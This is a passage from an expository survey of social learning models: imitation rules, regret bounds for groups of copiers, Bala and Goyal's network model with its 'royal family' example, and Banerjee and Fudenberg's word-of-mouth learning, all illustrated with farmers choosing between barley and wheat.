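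In laboratory experiments, people seem to use a cruder rule. Offerman and Schotter (2009), in *Imitation and luck*, found that imitating the best performer described their subjects' behaviour well, although this rule was not optimal in any of the tasks.

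## Copying one person and then checking the option: learning in finite groups

Most of the results so far describe very large populations or very long periods. Celis and colleagues study how well a group of a given size does within a given number of rounds. In their model, each person looks at what one other person chose and then checks how that option is currently doing.

### The rule

There are n people and K options. In each round, option j gives a good signal with a fixed probability gⱼ and a bad one otherwise. Everyone who looks at the option in that round sees the same signal, so this is a common shock. Each person takes two steps:

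- She finds an option to consider. Usually she considers the last choice of a random member of the group, but with a small probability μ she considers an option drawn at random from all K.
- She checks its latest signal. She adopts the option with probability β if the signal is good and with a lower probability β₀ if it is bad. If she doesn't adopt it, she sits out the round and her choice does not count towards any option's popularity.

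(Celis and colleagues write α for β₀, but α already stands for the fraction of people who reconsider.) For simplicity, they set β₀ = 1 − β. If β = 0.6, a person adopts an option six times in ten after a good signal and four times in ten after a bad one. She remembers nothing from earlier rounds.

### How close is this to the 1995 model?

Celis and colleagues treat Ellison and Fudenberg's word-of-mouth model, in which each farmer asks one neighbour, as a special case of their own model. They call barley's signal good in seasons when the weather favours barley, and wheat's signal good in all other seasons. β is then the probability that a farmer who compares two harvests picks the crop favoured by the weather, and it equals 0.92 when η = 2.

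After the conversion, a farmer checks only the crop she is considering, rather than comparing her neighbour's harvest with her own, and leaves her field empty if she rejects that crop. She also occasionally tries a crop that nobody has mentioned, which the must-see rule forbids.

The empty fields make a large difference. Suppose 30 percent of farmers grow barley, everyone reconsiders, nobody explores, and the season favours barley. With β = 0.92, barley's share rises to 48 percent in the 1995 model. In the new model, 92 percent of the farmers who consider barley plant it, but only 8 percent of those who consider wheat plant wheat. Two thirds of the fields are left empty, and barley grows on 83 percent of the rest.

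A season that favours barley multiplies the ratio of barley to wheat by 0.92/0.08 = 11.5, and a season that favours wheat divides it by 11.5. These effects cancel, so in a very large population barley always takes over if the weather favours it more than half of the time. In the 1995 model, farmers can herd on wheat under the same conditions, so good results for the new model do not automatically apply to the old one.

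### Regret

Celis and colleagues measure a group's performance by its regret, a standard measure in the theory of repeated decisions. Regret is the reward the group loses by not using the best option all along. If option 1 is the best, the average regret over T rounds is

regret(T) = g₁ − (1/T) · Σₜ Σⱼ E[Qⱼ(t − 1) · Rⱼ(t)],

where Qⱼ is option j's share among the people who adopted something, Rⱼ is 1 if its signal is good and 0 if it is bad, and E is the expected value. Suppose barley is good in 80 percent of seasons and wheat, independently, in 50 percent. If barley always has 60 percent of the planted fields, the average reward is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68, and the regret is 0.12. Choosing at random would give a regret of 0.15.

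Regret is a better measure for this model than whether everyone ends up on the best option, because the shares of people choosing each option may never settle. A run of bad signals can pull people away from the best option even after a very long time. But regret leaves out whatever people forgo by sitting out, which about half of the group does in a typical round when β = 0.6.

### Popularity in place of stored weights

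In a very large group, chance affects the shares only through the signals. The fraction of people who consider option j is

sⱼ = (1 − μ)Qⱼ + μ/K.

A fraction β of them adopt it if its signal is good, and 1 − β if it is bad. Call this fraction wⱼ. Option j's share among those who adopt something is then

Qⱼ(next round) = sⱼwⱼ / (s₁w₁ + … + s_K w_K).

Only the ratios between the w's matter. A good signal therefore multiplies an option's weight by β/(1 − β), relative to an option with a bad signal. Celis and colleagues write this factor as e^δ, so that

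δ = ln(β/(1 − β)),

which measures how strongly people react to a signal.

This is a noisy form of the *multiplicative weights* method from computer science. In the usual version, a single decision-maker stores a weight for every option. After each round, she multiplies the weight of each option that did well by a factor greater than one, then chooses each option with probability proportional to its weight. In the group, the number of people using an option serves as its weight, so nobody needs to store weights.

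Without exploration, an option's share is proportional to e^δ raised to the number of good signals it has given. With β = 0.6, e^δ is 1.5. After ten typical seasons, barley has had eight good signals and wheat five, so if they started with equal shares, the ratio is now 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1. After fifty seasons it is more than 400 to 1. Unlike in the 1993 model, the first season counts as much as the last, although with exploration the effect of older signals slowly fades.

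The group also has more information than any of its members. Each person checks one option a round, but the members of a large group together check every option, and the options' popularity responds to all of the signals.

Krafft, Zheng and colleagues (2016) developed the rule in *Human collective intelligence as distributed Bayesian inference* to explain the choices of amateur investors. They point out that the update can be read as Bayes' rule. Suppose people believe that one option gives good signals with probability β and that every other option does so with probability 1/2. If each option's popularity equals the probability that it is the best one, then its popularity after the next round equals the correctly updated probability, without anyone having to calculate it.

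This works only if people consider options in direct proportion to their popularity. In simulations by Krafft and colleagues, raising popularity to a power even slightly different from 1 made the group do much worse, while the exact value of β mattered little. The value σ = 1 has a similarly special role in Smallwood and Conlisk's model of consumers.

### Why people need both steps

If people copied without checking, each option's expected share would stay the same, as under Schlag's rule of always switching, and a finite group could end up at any of them by chance.

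Copying carries the effect of one season's checks into the next. If people checked without copying (μ = 1), they would still respond to each signal, but each season would start again from an even split. In the example with β = 0.6, barley's share would average 53 percent forever.

### The bounds and what they are worth

For an infinitely large group, Celis and colleagues prove that regret is at most 3δ. They assume that all options start with equal shares, that β is above 1/2 and no more than about 0.73, that μ is at most δ²/6, and that at least (ln K)/δ² rounds have passed. The bound comes from adding up three costs:

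regret(T) ≤ (ln K)/(δT) + δ + 6μ/δ.

The first loss comes from starting without knowing which option is best, and it shrinks over time. The second comes from reacting to individual signals that may be misleading, and the third comes from exploration. Under the stated conditions, none exceeds δ.

For a finite group the bound is 6δ. The proof compares the group with an infinite one that receives the same signals. Small random differences between the two can grow as much as fivefold each round, so even in a group of a million people the comparison guarantees nothing after about four rounds. Celis and colleagues therefore divide time into blocks and start a new comparison at the beginning of each. This works only because exploration keeps every option in use, so the infinite group can recover from any shares it has at the start of a block.

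When rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret cannot exceed 1, so the finite bound is informative only if δ is below 1/6. This requires β to be below about 0.54, which means people must respond to a good signal almost as they would to a bad one. Even then, the bound may be weaker than an obvious one. In the barley example, regret cannot exceed 0.3 even if everyone always grows wheat, and 6δ is below 0.3 only if β is below about 0.513.

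The group must also be enormous. Celis and colleagues give K^(1/δ²) as a rough guide to the required size, which is about 70 billion people for two options and δ = 1/6. The theorem's actual condition requires a group size more than a thousand digits long, but 25 rounds are enough.

These figures reflect the method of proof much more than the behaviour of the group. In the example with β = 0.6 and μ = 0.01, a very large group typically reaches 90 percent barley in fewer than twenty seasons, and barley's share then averages about 95 percent. Long-run regret is around 0.015, while 3δ is about 1.2. The theorem is of little use for predicting how a village would do, but it does show that a rule without memory can come arbitrarily close to the best possible result if people react weakly enough and the group is large enough.

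The advice to react weakly is still sound. Suppose again that μ = 0.01 and nearly everyone grows barley, and that wheat then has two good seasons in a row while barley has two bad ones. Wheat's share stays below 2 percent if β = 0.6 but jumps to about 42 percent if β = 0.92. When a group reacts strongly, its crop shares soon stop reflecting earlier seasons. Weak reactions help in much the same way as inertia did in the 1995 model.

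A designer who knew the number of rounds in advance could choose β to suit it, so that average regret would shrink towards zero as that number grew. But as Celis and colleagues note, a human group has whatever β its members happen to use.

### Everyone agrees on the best option

When exploration never stops, some people are always trying inferior options. In *Collaboratively Learning the Best Option, Using Bounded Memory* (Su, Zubeldia and Lynch, 2018), only people who have no favourite yet explore. Everyone else tries the favourite of a randomly chosen person and adopts it if it pays off. If it doesn't, they keep their old favourite instead of sitting out. People also act at their own random times, not all at once.

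They prove that the probability of everyone settling on the best option approaches 1 as the group grows. Suppose option A pays off 80 percent of the time and option B 40 percent, and everyone already has a favourite. Fans of B consider A as often as fans of A consider B, but A is twice as likely to pay off when tried. The number of A's fans therefore goes up twice as often as it goes down. This is a gambler's-ruin problem with favourable odds. If ten people favour A, the chance that A ever loses all its fans is at most (0.4/0.8)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand.

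The remaining step is to show that the best option gets enough fans before copying takes over. Exploration ensures this, and the number of early fans grows with the size of the group. Su and colleagues simulate the case above with 200 people and μ = 0.2, and the group moves quickly to A. Their theorem guarantees only a 47 percent chance that everyone will agree on A in that case, but more than 99.999 percent with 2,000 people.

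The payoffs in this model are independent draws, so luck averages out in a large group. Size alone can therefore rule out agreement on the wrong option, which it cannot do in the 1995 valley, where shocks are common to everyone.

The result also shows how much a group can add to its members' abilities. Each person remembers only the name of her current favourite, and Su and colleagues cite an older proof that someone working alone with any fixed amount of memory cannot reliably learn to use only the best option.

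### Total regret that stops growing

In *Simple Opinion Dynamics for No-Regret Learning*, Lazarsfeld and Alistarh (2023) object that average regret in the model of Celis and colleagues does not shrink to zero over time unless the group is exponentially large in the number of rounds. They also object that Su and colleagues prove eventual agreement without bounding how long complete agreement takes.

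Their own rule has neither exploration nor sitting out. After each round, a person meets a random member of the group and switches to that member's option with probability β times the reward it has just paid. Otherwise she keeps her own. If the rewards of options A and B this round are r_A and r_B, A's expected share next round is

x + β · x(1 − x)(r_A − r_B).

This is the 1995 equation for farmers who ask one neighbour, with β in place of α and the difference in rewards in place of 2q − 1.

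For rewards between 0 and 1, they set β = 1/4 and state that, with high probability, total regret is at most of order ln K + (ln n)³, however many rounds pass. An average regret of 6δ, by contrast, allows the total to grow by 6δ every round. Total regret can stop growing here because everyone ends up using the best option, within about √n rounds up to logarithmic factors. For 10,000 people, their formula 2√n · ln n gives about 1,800 rounds. When the options differ as much as barley and wheat above, agreement typically takes little more than a hundred rounds.

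The 1995 analysis suggests that these results need a further condition when the options are nearly equal. All users of an option receive the same reward in a round, so the luck is again a common shock. Suppose A pays 1 in 52 percent of rounds and B, independently, in 48 percent, and that both pay 0 otherwise. While A is rare, its share grows by a quarter when only A pays, which happens in 27 percent of rounds, and shrinks by a quarter when only B pays, which happens in 23 percent. Its average log growth is

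0.27 · ln 1.25 + 0.23 · ln 0.75 ≈ −0.006.

Ellison and Fudenberg's Lemma 1 therefore implies that A can die out even in an infinitely large group. If the group starts evenly split between A and B, the chance of this is roughly one in ten. This calculation is hard to reconcile with Lazarsfeld and Alistarh's theorems, which are stated for any fixed gap between the best option and the rest. A smaller β, such as 0.1, removes the problem because A's average log growth is then positive and only B can die out in a very large group.

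### When the best option changes

So far each option's quality has been fixed. In the theory of repeated decisions, *adversarial* rewards may change over time in any way, including the way that hurts the group most. Regret is then the group's shortfall relative to the single option that would have been best over the whole period.

Lazarsfeld and Alistarh prove that their rule can still do well for a short time. If people choose β to suit the number of rounds T, total regret is of order √(T ln K), which matches the best possible rate for a single decision-maker who sees every option's reward. But the guarantee requires T to be below ½ log₅ n, which is about seven rounds for a group as large as the world's population.

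They also use a simple example to show that the rule fails over long horizons. Option A pays 1 and option B pays 0 until everyone has very probably settled on A, and then the payoffs swap permanently. Nobody is left using B, so nobody can copy it, and the group loses 1 in every later round. Once the new payoffs have lasted longer than the old ones, B is the better option in hindsight, and total regret grows in proportion to time.

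A little exploration would let the group recover in this example. Under the rule of Celis and colleagues, with β = 0.6 and μ = 0.01, more than half of the users would be using option B about ten rounds after the swap. But their proof covers only fixed qualities, and it remains open whether some equally simple rule has low regret over long horizons for every possible sequence of rewards.

Agents with more elaborate methods can do better. *Near-Optimal Regret for Distributed Adversarial Bandits* (2026) gives a method in which agents pass messages to their neighbours every round and achieve nearly the lowest possible regret under adversarial rewards. But each message contains much more than the name of one option, so the method is a less plausible description of how people pick up habits from one another.

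### Bees and robots

Soma, Bouteiller and colleagues (2024), in *The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent*, extend the idea that a group of imitators can learn like a single decision-maker. They study a rule in which a person switches to someone else's option with a probability equal to its reward, which is Lazarsfeld and Alistarh's rule with β = 1. They show that in an infinitely large group, the share of people using each option changes exactly as one learner's probability of choosing it would change on average, if she raised the probability of each option she tried in proportion to its reward.

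Soma and colleagues prove a similar result for a simple model of honeybees choosing a nest site. A scout advertises her site by dancing, and she dances longer for a better site. Other scouts blindly follow the first dance they see, which is more likely to be for a better site because those dances last longer. In simulations with ten sites, 500 scouts nearly always found the best one, while much smaller groups often settled on a worse one. Real swarms of about 10,000 bees use some 200 to 500 scouts, but they warn against reading much into the match because they chose the simulation's settings fairly arbitrarily.

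Each simulated bee needed only about five others within reach for the group to behave as predicted. When each bee had only one other within reach, the length of the dance made no difference, and the group learned nothing. Soma and colleagues also note that a group relying on pure imitation can't respond when its chosen option deteriorates. Real bees partly avoid this problem because some scouts commit to a site without having seen a dance for it.

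Random variation can also distort what a group learns. *Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents* (2026) models small robots that tend to copy neighbours with higher rewards. When some strategies produce more variable rewards than others, the group can settle on something other than the best strategy. In Schlag's example, copying whoever did better had a similar flaw.

### Who can meet whom

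Celis and colleagues assume that everyone can meet everyone else, as do Lazarsfeld and Alistarh. A random encounter is then a fair sample of the whole group, so an option's chance of being considered equals its market share, apart from exploration. Lazarsfeld and Alistarh expect regret to depend on the network's shape when people can meet only some of the others, but they leave the question open.

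Su, Zubeldia and Lynch (2018), in *Collaboratively Learning the Best Option on Graphs, Using Bounded Local Memory*, prove that in some networks everyone still comes to agree on the best option. The network must be connected, so that news can travel between any two people. In a connected network, it is enough that everyone has the same number of neighbours, which can be small. Nobody's choice is then copied more often than others' merely because of her position in the network.

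## Learning from fixed neighbours: Bala and Goyal's network model

In the word-of-mouth models, a farmer asks a new random sample of farmers each season and forgets what she heard before. Real farmers often watch the same few fields for decades. Bala and Goyal's *Learning from Neighbours* (1998) studies people who have fixed links and remember everything they have seen, including their own results. If the network is connected, everyone ends up with the same long-run payoff, but it can be the lower one. Adding links can make this more likely.

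### What a farmer learns from her neighbours

After each harvest, a farmer sees what her neighbours planted and how well it did. She uses their results and her own to update her beliefs by Bayes' rule, then plants whichever crop she expects to do best in the next season. She never plants a crop just to learn more about it. Links can run one way, as when many small farmers watch a large estate whose owner pays no attention to them, so a network is connected only if a chain of links leads from every person to every other.

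An example adapted from *Learning from Neighbors* (Bala and Goyal 1996), an earlier draft of the paper, shows how beliefs change. Everyone knows that wheat, the familiar crop, gives a good harvest half of the time. Barley is new, and nobody knows whether it gives a good harvest 60 percent or 40 percent of the time. The true figure is 60 percent, so barley is the better crop. Each farmer's luck is independent of the others'.

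A good barley harvest is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely if barley is the better crop, and a bad one is 1.5 times as likely if it is the worse crop. A farmer's odds that barley is better are therefore

starting odds × 1.5^(good barley harvests seen − bad barley harvests seen).

She plants barley as long as these odds are above 1. Wheat harvests do not affect them.

Bala and Goyal call this farmer a bounded Bayesian because she learns from her neighbours' harvests but not from their choices. If a neighbour gives up barley after seeing it fail on fields the farmer cannot see, she infers nothing from the switch. A fully rational farmer would consider what the neighbour had seen, and might also leave the costly experiments to others. Bala and Goyal leave out both complications to isolate the effect of the network.

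### Why beliefs settle and payoffs become equal

Suppose a farmer is 65 percent sure that barley is better. She expects the next barley harvest to be good with probability 0.65 × 0.6 + 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.53. A good harvest would raise her confidence to about 74 percent, and a bad one would lower it to about 55 percent. Weighted by their probabilities, these average exactly 65 percent. A Bayesian's expected future belief always equals her current one, because if she expected to become more confident, she should be more confident already.

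A quantity that has no predictable drift and stays between 0 and 1 cannot keep making large swings forever. If her confidence kept moving between 40 and 60 percent, she could expect unlimited winnings by betting on barley each time it reached 40 and closing the bet at 60. Her confidence must therefore settle at some level, though not necessarily on the truth.

The argument for equal payoffs starts from what a farmer observes. If she plants a crop infinitely often, she learns how good it really is. She learns the same about any crop a neighbour plants infinitely often, and she would switch if it were better than her own. In the long run she must therefore do at least as well as everyone she watches.

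Now suppose that Ann watches Beth, Beth watches Carol, and Carol watches Ann. Ann does at least as well as Beth, Beth at least as well as Carol, and Carol at least as well as Ann, so all three do equally well. In any connected network, similar chains run between every two people in both directions, so everyone does equally well and crops with different average payoffs cannot both last.

This reasoning compares only crops that somebody keeps planting. If barley is the better crop but everyone has given it up, they all earn the same from wheat, and nobody sees the barley harvests that would show them their mistake.

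### How a few bad harvests can end learning

Suppose three farmers watch one another's fields and each starts out 65 percent sure that barley is better than wheat. In the first season they all plant barley, and one harvest is good and two are bad. Their confidence falls to 55 percent, so they plant barley again. The second season brings the same results, and their confidence falls to 45 percent. All three switch to wheat, and because they see no more barley harvests, their confidence stays at 45 percent for ever.

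The farmers are far from certain that barley is worse, and another season or two of trials could easily change their minds. But each farmer considers only the coming harvest, so a small expected loss is enough to stop her from planting it.

A lone farmer who starts at 65 percent eventually gives up the better crop with probability 44 percent. The probability is 35 percent for the group of three and just under 2 percent for a hundred farmers who all see one another's fields. The probability never reaches zero in a finite group like this, because every field can have a long enough run of bad luck at the same time.

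Optimism about barley is much safer than pessimism. Farmers who wrongly think it is better will plant it and discover their mistake, but those who wrongly think it is worse won't discover theirs because they won't plant it.

### The royal family

Bala and Goyal's best-known example shows that this problem can arise even with infinitely many farmers, although somebody's barley is bound to do well. The farmers live along a road, and each watches her own field, the fields on either side, and those of the same five people, whom Bala and Goyal call the royal family. These five could represent large estates or research farms, or the few product tests in a magazine that every shopper reads.

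Everyone again starts 65 percent sure that barley is better, and everyone plants it. With probability 0.4⁵, or about 1 percent, all five royals have a bad first harvest. A farmer elsewhere on the road then sees the royals' five bad harvests and at most three good ones nearby. Even with three good ones, her odds in favour of barley fall from 1.86 to 0.83, so she plants wheat the next season. Everyone else also switches to wheat, and no one in the valley grows barley again.

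About 60 percent of the farmers had a good barley harvest in that first season. Taken together, the valley's harvests were overwhelming evidence that barley was better, but each farmer saw only a few fields, including the same five bad ones.

The 1 percent is a minimum, because the royals can also mislead everyone more gradually. In Bala and Goyal's simulations with 100 people and royal families of up to ten, the chance that the population failed to learn was as high as 20 percent. Adding members to a small family tended to make failure more likely.

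The problem does not depend entirely on the bounded Bayesian rule. Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2015) show that a royal family can also block learning among strategic Bayesian agents, if there is a limit to how strong anyone's private evidence can be. *Learning in Canonical Networks* (Choi, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which a royal family network was more likely than two other networks to sustain agreement on a wrong answer. The subjects saw their neighbours' guesses but not their payoffs.

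### How separate neighbourhoods restore learning

Without the royal family, the same infinite population ends up growing barley with probability one. The proof relies on finding farmers whose neighbourhoods do not overlap. Its logic is easiest to follow with 300 farmers around a lake, each watching only the fields on either side of her own.

1. On any one field, the good barley harvests never fall behind the bad ones with probability 1 − 0.4/0.6 = 1/3.
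2. A farmer watches three fields, counting her own. With probability 1/27, this is true of all three. Her confidence then never drops below its starting level, and she plants barley for ever.
3. Every third farmer around the lake has a separate neighbourhood, so there are 100 independent chances of this. They all fail with probability (26/27)¹⁰⁰, or about 2.3 percent.
4. If even one farmer plants barley for ever, everyone must do equally well in the long run, so everyone ends up growing it.

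With 1,000 farmers, the chance of ending up with wheat is below four in a million. If the farmers also watched a royal family, the chance would be at least 1 percent. The extra links give each farmer more evidence but greatly raise the chance that the group fails to learn, because no two farmers' evidence is independent any more.

A royal family does less harm if some people ignore it. If only the farmers east of a certain point on the endless road watch the royals, the whole population still learns that barley is better. The western farmers find this out first, and the news spreads east from neighbour to neighbour.

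If everyone starts out thinking barley is probably worse, nobody tries it. The theorem therefore requires many farmers who have separate neighbourhoods and are also optimistic enough to try barley.

A single enthusiast can partly offset the effect of a royal family. If barley is better, a farmer who starts out 99 percent sure of it has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever giving it up, however many people she watches. As long as she keeps growing it, the others will eventually follow. Bala and Goyal prove that learning is certain if, for every possible truth, the population includes people arbitrarily close to sure of it. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, since learning then depends almost entirely on one person with a very favourable prior.

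Learning can also succeed if harvests can be extremely good. In the example, a good harvest multiplies the odds by only 1.5, so three good harvests cannot outweigh five bad ones. If yields followed a normal distribution, there would be no limit to how much one good harvest could raise the odds. Among infinitely many optimistic farmers whose neighbourhoods overlap only in the royal family, some would have harvests large enough to outweigh whatever results they saw from the royal family.

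### Fixed links compared with fresh samples

Bala and Goyal's farmers keep a lifetime record of harvests, so a worse crop cannot stay in use alongside a better one. Under the 1995 word-of-mouth rule, individual lucky harvests can keep the worse crop in use. However, Bala and Goyal's farmers may stop experimenting too soon.

The case for separate neighbourhoods, however, depends on their assumption that there are no common shocks. If a dry first summer ruined barley on every field around the lake, each farmer would see three bad harvests, her odds would fall to 0.55, and everyone would switch to wheat. Shared weather can mislead a whole population, as a royal family can, even if nobody is watched by more than two others.

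More communication also has the opposite effect on diversity from the 1995 model, where larger samples help keep both crops in use. Here, more links between groups make conformity more likely. Bala and Goyal consider two groups that start out favouring different but equally good crops. Suppose each group has ten farmers who all watch one another, and both crops succeed 60 percent of the time. If only one farmer in each group can see across to the other, both crops may last for ever. Each of those two farmers sees ten fields of their own group's crop and one of the other, so favourable evidence about their own crop can build up faster. If all twenty farmers see one another, they are certain to settle on the same crop.

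Fixed links also affect how a new crop spreads. Bala and Goyal simulated 400 farmers on a grid, each watching the eight surrounding fields. The new crop succeeded 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the old one. Only three farmers tried it at first, and one of them soon gave up. Clusters of adopters grew around the other two and had almost met by season 50, when 15 percent of the farmers were growing the new crop. Adoption reached 41 percent by season 100 and nearly 100 percent by season 200. A logistic curve fitted this history about as well as it fitted Griliches's data on hybrid corn. When the new crop succeeded 57 percent of the time, adoption took about half as long.

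### Neighbours who want different things

The argument for equal payoffs assumes that everyone wants the same thing from a crop. In *Conformism and diversity under social learning*, Bala and Goyal (2001) conclude that when preferences differ, the spread of a technology and the likelihood of conformity both depend on how much those preferences differ and on who interacts with whom.

Learning from neighbours can fail when they have different needs, as a chain of three farmers shows. Ann and Carol sell to a brewer who pays well for barley. Beth, who lives between them, feeds her crop to chickens that do better on wheat. Ann grows barley, and Beth can see that it does well but sensibly stays with wheat. Carol can see only Beth's fields, so if early bad luck has put her off barley, nothing she sees will change her mind and she will always earn less than Ann.

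A direct link between Ann and Carol would prevent this. More generally, Bala and Goyal's 1996 draft reports that the results on equal payoffs and learning still hold if the people with each kind of preference form a connected network among themselves.

### When being copied brings more influence

Bala and Goyal's royal family is influential from the start, but in *A Model of Opinion Dynamics Evolving via a Preferential Attachment Mechanism* (Sooraj M, Podder and Roy, 2026), people gain influence by being copied. Newcomers arrive one at a time, consult k earlier arrivals, and choose one of two options permanently. Everyone starts with the same weight β, and a person's weight rises by one each time a newcomer consults them and makes the same choice. The chance of being consulted is proportional to this weight.

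In one version, the newcomer effectively picks one of the k people at random, copies that person with probability p, and otherwise chooses the opposite. If p is above 1/2, Sooraj M and colleagues prove that there is only one possible long-run outcome, which here is an even split, whenever

β ≥ (2p − 1)(k − 1) / (4(1 − p)).

With p = 0.9 and k = 5, the right-hand side is 8. Starting weights of 8 or more keep the chances of being consulted fairly equal. If β is only 1, their equations imply that an even split is unstable. One option ends up with about 87 percent of the people, and its users receive about 97 percent of consultations.

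The imbalance grows because a newcomer increases the influence of everyone she consulted who shares her choice. If four of the five people she consulted use barley, choosing barley increases the influence of four people, while choosing wheat increases the influence of only one. When each newcomer consults only one person, this advantage disappears and the split is even for any β.

The model includes no payoffs, so the dominant option is no better than the other. Early chance determines which option gains the influential users, and later arrivals keep consulting those users.

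## Bayesian agents who ask a few others

Bala and Goyal's farmers remember every harvest they have seen but learn nothing from their neighbours' choice of crop. In Banerjee and Fudenberg's *Word-of-mouth learning*, people have no past observations to remember because each decides only once, but they correctly infer all they can from what a few others chose and how it turned out. If each person asks a representative sample of at least two people, the whole population ends up choosing the same option, and under somewhat stronger conditions it is the better one.

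### One decision per farmer

Each period, some farmers retire and newcomers replace them. A newcomer asks N randomly chosen working farmers what they planted and how satisfied they are, then commits to a crop for life. Banerjee and Fudenberg have in mind decisions such as switching to a new database or joining a retirement plan, where a mistake is expensive or takes years to discover. One crop is permanently better, and farmers face individual luck but no common shocks.

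Everyone also knows how the process works, so a newcomer knows how popular barley would be by now if it were the better crop and how popular it would be if it were not. She can therefore treat the mix of crops in her sample as evidence of which is better. Ellison and Fudenberg thought this kind of calculation was too hard for a shopper.

Suppose that barley is the better crop, but newcomers start out thinking that either crop is equally likely to be better. What each newcomer hears about harvests amounts to a hint that is right 60 percent of the time, and every farmer retires after one period. The first generation has only its hints, so 60 percent of it plants barley.

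Now let each newcomer ask two people. In the second generation, 36 percent hear of barley twice, 16 percent hear of wheat twice, and 48 percent hear of one each. Hearing of the same crop twice multiplies the odds in its favour by (0.6/0.4)² = 2.25, while a hint changes them by a factor of only 1.5. These newcomers therefore plant the crop they heard about, whatever their hint. Those with a split sample follow the hint. Barley's share becomes 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.6, or 64.8 percent, and in general

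x(next generation) = x² + 2x(1 − x) · 0.6 = x + 0.2 · x(1 − x).

Barley's share passes 90 percent in the tenth generation and 99 percent in the twenty-first, although later farmers get no better hints than the first farmers did.

### The improvement argument

Banerjee and Fudenberg start their proof by observing that any newcomer could copy the first person she asks. Since that person is a random member of the population, the newcomer would then do as well on average as the existing farmers. Newcomers who choose optimally must do at least this well, so the average payoff never falls.

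The average payoff keeps rising until everyone grows the same crop. To see why, suppose a newcomer could do no better than copy the first person she asks. The order in which she asks people is arbitrary, so copying the second person must be just as good. If one grows barley and the other wheat, both crops must be optimal, so she is indifferent between them whatever she hears about the harvests. That is impossible if harvest reports contain any information, because a good report and a bad one would lead her to different beliefs. So whenever a newcomer might ask people who grow different crops, she can do better than copying, and the average payoff rises.

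### Why one informant is not enough

A newcomer who asks only one person never gets a split sample. In the example, hearing of one barley grower multiplies the odds that barley is better by 1.5, and a contrary hint exactly cancels this. She therefore does no better by using her hint than by copying, and barley's share stays at 60 percent forever.

With more varied hints, the share may rise for a while. But if hints have a maximum strength, copying eventually becomes reliable enough to outweigh any hint. Everyone then copies, no new information enters the population, and the valley ends up with a diversity of choices.

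A third informant helps a lot. In the example, newcomers who ask three people can simply follow the majority from the third generation on, and barley's share passes 99 percent in the seventh generation. Banerjee and Fudenberg prove that with samples of three or more, the population reaches conformity even if people report only their choices, not their results.

The samples also have to differ from person to person. If all newcomers heard from the same people, as they nearly do in models of information cascades, there might be no one with a split sample who has to rely on the harvest reports.

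### When everyone agrees on the wrong crop

Conformity is efficient if newcomers also know how the crops' initial popularity depended on which crop was better, and if some harvest reports are bad enough to overturn a newcomer's initial belief.

A consensus can last only if it depends on which crop is better. Suppose everyone would end up growing barley whether or not it was better. A newcomer would then learn nothing from seeing that everyone in her sample grew barley, so she would fall back on her initial belief. A bad enough report about barley would make her plant wheat, and the consensus would break up.

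The valley can settle on the worse crop if the initial share of farmers growing each one is uncertain. Perhaps an unknown number of the first barley growers just liked novelty. A newcomer who meets only barley growers then cannot tell whether barley is good or merely had many early enthusiasts. When the two possible mistakes are equally bad, the chance that such a consensus is wrong is at most 1/(1 + r), where r is the largest factor by which harvest reports can change a newcomer's odds that one crop is better. This bound is 40 percent for r = 1.5 and 10 percent for r = 9. Banerjee and Fudenberg also find that after a small disturbance that raises the average payoff, the population moves away from these inefficient outcomes and does not return.

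### What makes the difference from the 1995 rule

A newcomer has no harvest of her own, so if she asks two people, she has as many reports as a farmer in the 1995 model who asks one neighbour. Both plant the crop they hear about if the two reports are about the same one, and otherwise plant the crop with the better harvest. The equation for barley's share also has the same form, with 0.2 in place of 2q − 1, but the factor is always positive here, whereas in the 1995 model it changed sign with the weather. With two reports, then, the better crop takes over because there are no common shocks, and Bayesian reasoning makes no difference.

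With larger samples, the 1995 rule's neglect of popularity matters as well. Suppose that newcomers ask three people, and that those with a mixed sample ignore the count and follow the harvest comparison, which is still right 60 percent of the time. Barley's share then follows

x(next generation) = x³ + 3x(1 − x) · 0.6,

and settles at 80 percent. The Bayesian newcomers, with the same sample size and the same hints, go to 100 percent.

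The Bayesian newcomers can safely rely on the count only because they know that most farmers in the example grow the better crop from the start. If wheat, the worse crop, had started with 60 percent of farmers and newcomers still followed the majority of the three they asked, they would move the valley to wheat just as quickly.

### Hearing more from some people than from others

So far, everyone has been equally likely to be sampled. That would not be true if people read a magazine that always interviews one grower of each crop. Its readers would learn nothing from a crop's popularity, so every generation would face the same decision with the same quality of evidence, and in the example barley would stay at 60 percent.

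People may also notice rare choices more. Banerjee and Fudenberg show that this can prevent agreement even though everyone knows about the bias and allows for it. Suppose only 1 percent of farmers still grow wheat, but they are conspicuous enough to make up 20 percent of the people newcomers ask. With samples of two, 4 percent of newcomers hear only about wheat. Meeting two wheat growers would be very unlikely if barley were better, so these newcomers plant wheat, and its share rises. With samples of three, just 0.8 percent hear only about wheat, too few to make wheat spread on their own.

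When almost everyone already uses the better option, over-representing the popular choice helps keep the few remaining users of the worse option from winning converts. In other situations it can do harm, because, as Banerjee and Fudenberg note, the population can settle with a majority for the same option whether or not that option is better.

Over-representing satisfied people is much more helpful. Suppose that 60 percent of barley growers and 40 percent of wheat growers are satisfied, and that satisfied farmers are twice as likely to talk about their crop. In an evenly split valley, 53 percent of the people a newcomer hears from grow barley, so even blind copying would move the valley towards the better crop. This strengthens the improvement argument, because copying now beats the existing average instead of only matching it. Banerjee and Fudenberg prove that if the better option is always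 over-represented in this way, the population converges on it from any starting point.

Satisfied people may not talk more than dissatisfied ones. Banerjee and Fudenberg cite a marketing writer's claim that a happy customer tells three people and an unhappy one tells ten. If so, the worse option would be over-represented, and agreement on the better one could be unstable.

### Seeing the harvest but not the method

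The improvement argument requires people to see what others chose. A farmer, however, can often see how tall her neighbour's maize is but not how much fertiliser went into it. Wolitzky (2018), in *Learning from Others' Outcomes*, studies newcomers who see whether each of K other people succeeded but not what those people did.

Suppose that maize fails 10 percent of the time with a full teaspoon of fertiliser per plant. With half a teaspoon, it fails either 20 percent of the time, which is worth the saving, or 30 percent of the time, which isn't. Farmers initially think half a teaspoon is probably the better choice, so they all use it. At this stage, a failed crop is evidence that half a teaspoon is too little, because failures are more common if it is.

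If the farmers eventually chose the right amount, this would have to reverse. They would all use half a teaspoon if that was enough, and 20 percent of crops would fail. Otherwise they would all use a full teaspoon, and only 10 percent would fail. A failed crop would then be evidence that half a teaspoon is enough.

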